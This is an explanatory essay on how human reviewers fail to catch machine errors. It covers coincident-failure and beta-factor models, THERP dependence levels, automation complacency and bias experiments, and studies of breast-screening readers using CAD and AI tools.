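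The coincident-failure ratio is easier to interpret. To get the escape rate expected under independence, Ghanem uses the checker's miss rate on unrelated errors, meaning errors that someone has planted without reference to what the producer gets wrong:

coincident-failure ratio = observed escape rate ÷ (producer's error rate × checker's miss rate on unrelated errors)

The producer's error rate cancels out of the fraction, leaving the checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors divided by its miss rate on unrelated errors. For the clerk, this is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. A ratio of 1 means that the producer and checker fail independently, a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together, and a lower ratio means that they tend to fail on different cases. In terms of the covariance, the ratio is 1 + Cov(b, t) ÷ (E[b] × E[t]).

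A good checker can have a high ratio. Someone who misses 1% of unrelated errors and 10% of the software's errors has a ratio of 10, but would let through only 2 of the firm's 20 wrong invoices. The clerk's ratio cannot exceed 5, because nobody can miss more than 100% of the errors. A designer also needs the escape rate, because the ratio measures only how far wrong the independence assumption is.

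### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

Counting escapes leaves out the damage a reviewer can do to correct work. A clerk may "correct" a total that was right, and a doctor may dismiss a tumour that the software correctly marked. The sequential model that Strigini and colleagues use for breast screening includes both kinds of failure:

P(human fails) = P(human fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(human fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

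The vertical bar means "given that". The first product covers failures that happen even though the machine was right, and the second is the escape rate. If the machine influences the person, the two conditional probabilities change, so an analyst has to estimate them from people using the machine.

The difference between those two probabilities is the importance index. Strigini and colleagues call it t(x), but the letter d avoids confusion with the checker's miss probability:

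d(x) = P(human fails | machine wrong, case x) − P(human fails | machine right, case x)

If d is 1, the person fails exactly when the machine is wrong. If d is 0, the person fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. The chance that the person fails on case x is P(human fails | machine right, x) + P(machine wrong, x) × d(x), and the person's overall failure rate is the average of this over all cases.

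Strigini and colleagues work through an example with invented but realistic numbers. It includes only patients who have cancer. The machine fails when it doesn't mark the signs of cancer, and the reader fails when they don't recall the patient for further tests.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
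| Machine wrong | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when the machine is wrong | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Reader fails when the machine is right | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Importance index, d | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 0.143 | 0.605 |

For easy cases, the overall failure rate is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.143. For difficult cases, it is 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.605. Weighting these rates by the shares of easy and difficult cases in the clinic gives 0.189, so readers miss 189 of every 1,000 cancers. The rate in the trial is higher, at 0.235, because the proportion of difficult cases is twice as large. Applying the trial's figure directly to the clinic would therefore overstate the readers' failure rate.

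Suppose the developers can cut the machine's failures tenfold on either the easy cases or the difficult ones. The field failure rate falls from 0.189 to 0.187 if they choose the easy cases, and to 0.171 if they choose the difficult ones. The easy cases are nine times as common, but readers handle them almost equally well whether or not the machine marks them.

A developer who tested the machine alone would choose the wrong improvement. In the field, the original machine fails to mark 10.4% of cancers. Improving it on easy cases lowers that to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult cases lowers it only to 6.7%. But the improvement on easy cases helps the whole pipeline catch only 2 more cancers per 1,000, while the improvement on difficult cases helps it catch 18 more.

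Even a machine that never failed would leave a failure rate of 0.166 (0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40), because readers sometimes fail when the machine is right. Reducing the rate further would require better readers or a change in how they respond when the machine is right.

Using averages gives the wrong result in this model too. The machine's average failure rate is 0.104 and the average importance index is 0.086. Multiplying them and adding the 0.166 gives 0.175, which is less than the true 0.189. The difference of 0.014 is the covariance between the machine's failure rate and the index, which is positive because the machine fails most on the cases where its failures affect the outcome most.

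The index is a limited guide to design. It does not measure how much the machine helps compared with having no machine, because a reader given misleading marks may do worse than one given none. A class can also have a high index even when readers ignore the machine, if it mixes easier cases that the reader and machine both tend to get right with harder ones that both tend to get wrong.

The forecasts of 0.187 and 0.171 also assume that readers react to the improved machine as they did to the old one. Strigini and colleagues recognised that readers might become less attentive as the machine improved, but thought this less of a danger in screening because cancers are rare and the machine seldom misses one, so readers might not notice the improvement. A clerk who sees several software errors a day is more likely to notice when they become rare.

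### The beta factor

Engineers often need an estimate before they have any data on which cases are difficult. A common shortcut is the beta factor, β, which Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes as the probability that a failure in one component comes with failures in the others from a common cause. For two similar components that each fail with probability p, the usual calculation is:

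joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a β of 0.1 raises the rate of joint failure from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Nearly all of these joint failures come from common causes, so a third pump exposed to the same causes would hardly help.

Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, who had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Their example is a system of three components that works as long as at least two of them do and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Components that fail 1.8% of the time would be good enough if failures were independent, but with a realistic allowance for common causes, they must fail less than 0.5% of the time.

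IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a checklist for choosing β. Assessors give points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies, simple design, staff training and environmental testing. The total score determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 10%. The checklist makes assessors look for specific defences, but the points are based on engineering judgement. The method also covers only hardware failures, so it provides no β for a clerk and a program that misread the same 7, or for two programs that follow the same mistaken rule.

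The idea is still useful for a pipeline if β stands for the share of the producer's errors that the checker has no chance of catching. If the checker misses a fraction m of the others, then:

escape rate = producer's error rate × (β + (1 − β) × m)

β is 0.15 for the stale price list, which caused 3 of the software's 20 errors. With m at 0.2, the formula gives 20 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 6.4 escapes, the same as before.

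Designers who use β to forecast the effect of an improvement usually assume that β will stay the same. Littlewood questions this, because making components more reliable might remove shared and separate faults in equal proportion or might leave the shared ones untouched. He found little hard evidence either way. Suppose the invoice firm keeps its old price list but buys better handwriting recognition, which cuts the software's errors from 20 to 10. The list still causes 3 errors, so β doubles to 0.3. Escapes fall from 6.4 to 4.4, whereas a constant β would have given 3.2.

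### Five levels of dependence between people

Nuclear engineers have a similar shortcut for human errors. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst first estimates how often a person would fail at a task considered on its own, then decides how strongly that task depends on the one before it. For each of five levels of dependence, the handbook gives a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first.

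In the table, m is the checker's miss rate on unrelated errors, and the last column applies a miss rate of 20% to the invoice software's 20 errors.

| Dependence | Miss rate after a first failure | If m is 1% | If m is 20% | Escapes from 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 1% | 20% | 4 |
| Low | (1 + 19m) ÷ 20 | 6% | 24% | 4.8 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) ÷ 7 | 15% | 31% | 6.3 |
| High | (1 + m) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 60% | 12 |
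| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 20 |

These are all the escape formula with β set to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The clerk who misses 60% of the software's errors is at the high level.

The choice of dependence level matters most when the checker is good. Moving from zero to low dependence increases the number of missed errors by a fifth for a checker who misses 20% of unrelated errors, but multiplies it by six for one who misses 1%. Under low dependence, no checker can have a miss rate below 5%. The formulas also cannot represent negative dependence, so an analyst cannot give credit for a checker who is especially good at catching the producer's mistakes.

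Swain and Guttmann documented no technical grounds for these fractions and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts still use them unchanged. Choosing a level also takes judgement. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, explain that existing methods base the level on what two actions have in common, such as personnel or location. With a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts instead assess how the first failure changes the circumstances of the actions that follow.

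That question suits automated pipelines better than a list of common features does. A clerk and a program have no personnel in common, and "location" means little for software, so such a list might suggest zero dependence. An analyst who asks what the clerk sees after the software has made an error would notice that the wrong total is already on the screen. But THERP is meant for one human action following another, so there is little reason to expect its fractions to be accurate for a person checking a machine. They are more useful for testing whether a design would still be acceptable if dependence were moderate or high.

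### Halving the machine's errors

Suppose a machine processes 10,000 items and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every item and misses 20% of unrelated errors but 50% of the machine's errors. If the reviewer and the machine failed independently, 40 errors (20% of 200) would pass both. Instead, 100 errors (50% of 200) do, so the coincident-failure ratio is 100/40, or 2.5.

The developers then release a better version that makes only 100 errors in 10,000 items, but the reviewer's miss rate rises to 80%, so 80 errors escape. Although the machine makes half as many errors as before, the number that escape falls by only a fifth. The reviewer still reads 10,000 items but catches 20 errors instead of 100, or one for every 500 items.

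Halving the machine's errors cannot increase escapes in this example, because a miss rate of 50% can at most double. Escapes could increase with a better reviewer. If the miss rate had risen from 20% to 60% as the machine's errors halved, escapes would have risen from 40 to 60.

The rise to 80% can happen even if the reviewer is as careful as before. The developers mostly learn about errors that the reviewer catches, so they are likely to fix those. Suppose they eliminate 80 of the 100 errors that the reviewer used to catch and 20 of the 100 that the reviewer used to miss. The reviewer then misses 80 of the remaining 100 errors.

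Alternatively, the new version might remove both kinds of error equally, leaving 50 of each. The reviewer now finds the machine wrong less often, begins to skim, and misses 30 of the 50 errors that careful reading would have caught. Together with the 50 that careful reading would not have caught, 80 errors escape, as before.

The reviewer's miss rate on unrelated errors can help distinguish these explanations. If it is still 20%, the machine's remaining errors are probably just harder to spot, and the coincident-failure ratio has risen to 4. If the reviewer has begun to skim, the miss rate on unrelated errors should rise too. If it reached 32%, the ratio would still be 2.5, so a manager who watched only the ratio would see no change.

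## Why reviewers stop checking a reliable machine

Many people in experiments since the early 1990s have checked a machine's work less carefully once its errors became rarer. Psychologists first studied this habit in simulated cockpits, and they still disagree about what causes it and whether "complacency" is a fair name for it. They disagree partly because several mechanisms can lead to the same missed error, and some of them affect people who are trying hard.

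### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, put 40 people through four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

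After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about four in five. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and the participants missed them because they were busy steering and managing fuel. The group that did badly included people whose automation was consistently mediocre, which suggests that steady reliability may matter as well as high reliability.

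Something similar happens in real cockpits. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency, Gawron (2019) describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason was distraction by another task. Her example is an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 while its crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear light.

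A rival theory is that people pay less attention because they have too little to do. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls. If they are right, relieving a reviewer of other duties could make the checking worse. The good results when monitoring was the only task count against this, at least for half-hour sessions. They are weaker evidence about a whole shift, when a person with nothing else to do may find a distraction or bring one, as the Uber operator in Tempe did.

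### What a reviewer learns from experience

People also check less because they come to expect fewer errors, but the experience that leads them to expect this can be misleading. The invoice firm's software makes 20 errors in 1,000 invoices, and the clerk catches 8. Unless the clerk hears about customers' complaints, the software appears to make one error in 125 invoices, when it actually makes one in 50. If the clerk then checks less carefully and catches only 5, the software will appear to have improved.

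Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this missing feedback matters. In one of their experiments, students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four, the model argued either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

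With this feedback, the model persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce students' reliance on the model. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the model persuaded 90% of students on questions they were unsure about if all its previous answers had been right, and 89% if all had been wrong.

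The students could sometimes recognise a bad argument. In the first four conversations without feedback, the model changed their minds more often when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (48%). But rejecting a wrong answer did not make them warier of the next one. A reviewer who corrects a machine's mistake and moves on may also learn little about the machine.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust was high from the first conversation, although they had expected it to build up over several correct answers. It fell only when people learned that the model had been wrong, and even then it could fall slowly. In their first experiment, after feedback had exposed four errors, the model still persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had told the models to be as persuasive as possible, and five short chats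 are very different from months of reviewing. Still, the experiments suggest that reviewers can rely too much on a machine before they have seen it perform reliably.

A good record does not always reduce checking. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 36 people did three jobs from a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to verify 144 decisions by an automatic controller that made no mistakes. People who thought they alone were responsible for verifying the controller fully checked 112 decisions on average, and checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on. Those who thought a partner was verifying the same decisions checked 85, and checked slightly fewer as time went on. Together, the two partners covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone. Psychologists call this drop in individual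 effort social loafing. The invoice firm should expect some of it if it hires a second clerk and the first clerk knows.

### When the machine raises no alert

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, during which 100 events called for a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events, and for another six it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

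Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events on the same instruments, so the events' difficulty cannot explain the gap. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

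The students underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Someone can believe that a machine is often wrong and still rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The aid nevertheless raised the overall score from 83.7 correct responses in 100 to 88.7. Skitka's figures imply that users made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. That is a net benefit in a simulator where every event counts the same, but it would be a net harm if the 12 were emergencies such as engine fires.

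The absence of an alert is also informative, which makes it hard to ignore. Suppose the invoice software starts flagging orders it has trouble reading. It flags 100 of every 1,000, and these include 15 of its 20 errors. The other 900 contain only 5 errors, or 1 in 180, so a clerk with limited time should check the flagged ones more carefully than the rest. The clerk will then catch more errors overall but be more likely to miss those 5.

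A reader who has learned that areas left unmarked by the breast-screening program seldom contain cancer may search them less thoroughly. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) call this normative reliance, because it follows from sound reasoning about what the alerts mean. They drew many of their ideas from studying readers who used the program.

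A program that marks suspicious areas can also lead a reader to miss some cancers even if the reader searches the whole image. Working alone, a cautious reader might recall a patient because of a faintly suspicious shadow. With the program, the reader knows that a mark may still draw attention to the shadow, and that the clinic cannot cope with too many recalls. Since the marks prompt some extra recalls, the reader compensates by requiring stronger evidence before recalling anyone for an unmarked shadow. The reader may then find more cancers in total but miss some they would have caught alone.

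Readers can also do worse with the program when they distrust it. If a correct mark is among a cluster of obviously false ones, a reader may dismiss them all. Explaining away false marks also leaves less time for the search. Readers may still rely on a program they have little faith in when an X-ray is very hard to interpret and they have no better evidence. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect.

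### Errors that turn up rarely

Even with no machine to rely on, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

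People who keep finding nothing tend to give up each search sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, false alarms fell as misses rose. This suggests that people became less willing to report a target, since seeing less well or trying less hard would not by itself reduce false alarms.

Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of the misses might come from people pressing the wrong key after getting into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" hundreds of times. When the experimenters let people correct their answers, most of the extra misses disappeared. Other researchers then found that in harder searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could correct their answers. An undo button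 probably helps only reviewers who notice an error just after answering.

The effect applies to the machine whose errors were halved. According to Grier et al. (2003), laboratory studies of vigilance usually make 2% to 5% of events targets, and real work may have fewer. The invoice software is wrong 2% of the time, which is already at the bottom of that range. If its developers halve its errors, the clerk may miss a larger share of those that remain, even if the clerk's opinion of the software doesn't change and the errors are no harder to spot.

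### Skills that go unused

Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on supervising industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the machine. The operator then has to judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

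The operator's other remaining task is to take over when the machine fails. Operators who seldom run the process by hand get worse at it, and even experienced ones may lose their skill. Yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

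Her essay is an argument and reports no experiment. Much of it applies to reviewing, because a reviewer needs to know what a correct answer looks like. A clerk who priced every order by hand would notice a discount that seemed too generous, but might miss it after two years of approving totals instead.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

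The doctors were experienced, and the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, with no control group of doctors who had never used the AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have contributed. For example, the total number of examinations, with and without the AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors find less when they are in a hurry.

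Even if exposure to the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have got used to a system that pointed out growths and searched less actively on the days it was off. That habit might reverse within a week, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the skill. The study gives hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without the AI, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill they will lose.

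### Experts and training

The most influential attempt to connect these findings is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete, people move their attention away from the automated one. Each time nothing goes wrong, they have more reason to do it again, which Cymek and colleagues, following other researchers, call learned carelessness. Attention also helps explain errors of commission, because some people who follow wrong advice have looked straight at the reading that contradicts it without taking it in.

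Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings suggest that hiring experienced reviewers and reminding them to be careful is not enough.

The conclusion about training is slightly too strong. Skitka's report describes a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some of them about automation bias and how to avoid it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported in a journal article that this training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither type of error.

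A plausible reason for the difference is that a recommendation gives a trained person an obvious moment to remember the training and check the instruments. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing on the screen marks that moment. If the attention account is right, designers should therefore reduce the work that competes with checking and build the check into the task, instead of trusting reviewers to remember it.

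### How much checking is enough?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to how researchers had diagnosed complacency. They argue that to call a person complacent, a researcher must work out how often that person should have looked, then show that they looked less often. A missed failure does not prove that someone checked too little, because anyone with several things to watch must divide their time between them, and even the best possible schedule will miss some failures.

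In Skitka's simulator, for example, a gauge in the red zone returned to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded. Someone who looked at it every 15 seconds would miss a third of these events, but would still be doing everything right if steering needed the other 14 seconds. The students without an aid missed very few events, so looking more often was clearly possible. Moray and Inagaki wanted to know whether it was still worthwhile for students whose aid announced 94% of the events.

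Whether the invoice firm's clerk should keep checking depends on costs. Suppose a proper check costs 25 cents of the clerk's time, an invoice that goes out wrong costs the firm $50, and the clerk catches 2 in 5 of the software's errors. If 1 invoice in 50 is wrong, a check saves 40 cents on average (1/50 × 2/5 × $50), so it is worth doing. If 1 in 100 is wrong, a check saves only 20 cents, which is less than it costs. A clerk who stopped checking every invoice at that point would let more errors through but would not be complacent. The firm may dislike this result, perhaps because the $50 leaves out the harm to customers. In that case, it should correct the figure before blaming the clerk.

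*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Unlike the invoice calculation, the model gives the same best strategy however reliable the automation is, so its results probably depend a good deal on which penalties it includes.

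Cymek and colleagues avoid part of the objection because they counted checks instead of missed failures and asked participants to verify every decision. Participants who believed they had a partner fell further short of that standard than those who believed they were alone. It is still arguable whether checking all 144 decisions of a faultless controller was the best use of participants' time.

Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" for a different reason. They argue that it blames the reviewer's character and so leads managers towards training and reprimands. Reprimands won't remove some of the mechanisms they describe, which are reasonable responses to uncertainty or an inherent part of how people react to alerts.

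On Moray and Inagaki's view, a designer should work out how often a reviewer needs to look, and at what, before judging any reviewer. If a reviewer following the right schedule would still miss too many errors, the design is at fault, and the designer could keep warnings on the screen for longer or give the reviewer less to watch. Alberdi and colleagues would have the designer first find out which mechanism is at work. Making readers record a decision before they see the program's marks might keep them searching as thoroughly as before. It would not help much if the problem was that they now wanted stronger evidence, and the extra step could add to the time pressure. Alberdi and colleagues also recommend examining different kinds of case separately, because a program that helps the average patient can raise the risk for patients of a particular age or ethnic group.

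### Does more automation make failures worse?

Designers also have to decide how much to automate. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they knew less about what was going on and coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as presenting information.

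Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed this trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Many of the experiments supporting it had used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They doubted that designers of complex workplaces should rely on it.

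Wickens and colleagues replied the same year with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argued that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, not measured routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness of the situation poorly, and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

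The reply weakens the nuclear study as evidence against the trade-off, but evidence that the trade-off affects professionals in complex workplaces is still missing. If Wickens and colleagues are right, the invoice firm should be more willing to let its software read the slips than decide the total, even if the software is good at both. Jamieson and Skraaning's view gives the firm no such rule, so it would have to test both versions with its own clerks on real orders, including some on which the software fails.

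## How often professionals catch a machine's errors

A test of that kind will mislead the invoice firm if it produces only one score. The software is right on 98 invoices in 100, so a clerk who approves everything also scores 98% while catching no errors. The firm needs to know how the clerk does on the 2 the software gets wrong. In experiments since 2004, professionals who saw a machine's output were right on between a fifth and three-fifths of the cases it got wrong. The tasks and errors differ so much that this range is only a starting point for planning. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening.

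### Cancers that the program left unmarked

In the early 2000s, Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial of a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with the program's marks and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change how many women with cancer or how many healthy women the readers recalled for further tests. But the program failed on only about 15 of the cancers, too few to show how readers responded to its failures.

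For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases in which the CAD program failed far more often than in an earlier trial. Twenty readers from that trial judged the cases with the program's marks, and nobody warned them about the change. They recalled only 52% of the 30 cancers. To find out whether the program had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers showed the same X-rays, without marks, to 19 other readers.

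| What the program marked | Cancers | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Readers in the second group never saw the program's output, yet they missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 54% of those it had left unmarked, so the same cancers were hard for the readers and the program. Readers who did see the output missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, which suggests that the missing marks influenced them. The sequential equation for breast screening requires these separate rates, which cannot be calculated from a trial that reports only an average.

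The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers who used the program were radiologists, the most qualified kind of reader, compared with 6 of the 19 who did not use it. If anything, this difference should have favoured the program's users.

A difference in the two groups' general reluctance to recall women is harder to rule out. The program's users recalled fewer cancers of every kind, including those it had marked correctly, and slightly fewer healthy women. A group that was more reluctant to recall anyone would produce this pattern, and its reluctance would have the least effect on obvious cancers. Having the program might have caused the reluctance, but comparing two separate groups cannot show whether it did.

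Some of the cancers may also have been occult, meaning invisible on an X-ray. Six experienced readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to class six cancers as probably occult. Four of these were among the nine unmarked cancers. Excluding those four leaves only five unmarked cancers, on which readers still made the right decision less often with the program (33% of the time) than without it (54%).

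The published percentages also imply that about a third of the readers without the program recalled the four unmarked cancers classed as occult, compared with about 6% of those with it. Those readers may have recalled the women because of some other feature, or the cancers may not have been completely invisible.

The program had failed on about 3 in 10 cancers in the original trial and failed on 2 in 3 here. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had failed on the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the original trial because fewer of them were distracting. Readers who had not noticed the change could not have adjusted their checking to it.

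### Help for weaker readers, harm for the best

The lack of an average effect in the original trial could have concealed opposite effects that cancelled out, so Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program. They measured each reader's ability, also without the program, as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the program's marks changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty.

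The marks raised the 44 less able readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. They lowered the six most able readers' recall rate for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or roughly 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it was least reliable where a good reader's skill mattered most. Without the program, the six best readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the others 29%. A fall of 14.5 points in the best readers' rate would eliminate that 11-point advantage.

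Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the group boundaries after seeing where the effects were. With six readers in the top group, the true loss could plausibly be from 3 to 26 points. Luck may also explain some of the loss, because readers who rank among the six best on one occasion tend to do slightly worse on the next, with or without a program. The researchers doubted that luck explained much of it. Luck alone should also have brought the six back towards the other readers' level, not below it. They ended slightly below it, but 90 decisions are too few to give that difference much weight.

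A manager who gives the hardest cases to the best reviewer may waste some of that reviewer's skill if the reviewer can see the machine's answer from the start.

### Newer tools for breast screening

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the same readers with and without AI instead of comparing separate groups. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Readers recalled a median of 71% of those 14 for further tests when reading alone, and 39% when using the tool.

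Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on these cancers with the tool and 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the fall of 32 points, so readers probably judged some features differently after looking at them, as well as searching less.

The tool had also wrongly marked the X-rays of 14 healthy women. Readers correctly cleared only 21% of these women when working without the tool, but 39% when using it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, describes one such X-ray. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did when they saw the tool's marks, which carried suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers, even though the marks were false alarms.

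Readers thus recalled fewer women in both categories, as the program's users had in 2004. Everyone used the tool in the second round, so part of the change could have occurred because readers were generally more reluctant to recall women the second time. The researchers recommend setting such tools to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also recommend not adding marks, because marks slow readers down. These goals conflict, because a more sensitive setting normally produces more marks.

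Tools like this can still improve average results. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 experiment, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers considered this more efficient, and on average it was. The same habit is harmful when the cancer is in a part of the breast that the tool has not marked.

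In other experiments, radiologists could accept or reject a suggested category. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

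The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The gap between the two figures in each group combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, so its figures do not carry over directly to a tool in use.

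Developers often add a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most affected the AI's answer. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), tested whether heatmaps help when the answer is wrong. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with both advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

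The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of the altered cases when they saw it first, or 18% with heatmaps. When they recorded their own reading before seeing the advice, they changed a correct reading to match it in 34% of cases, or 17% with heatmaps. Recording their own reading first therefore gave them little protection against wrong advice.

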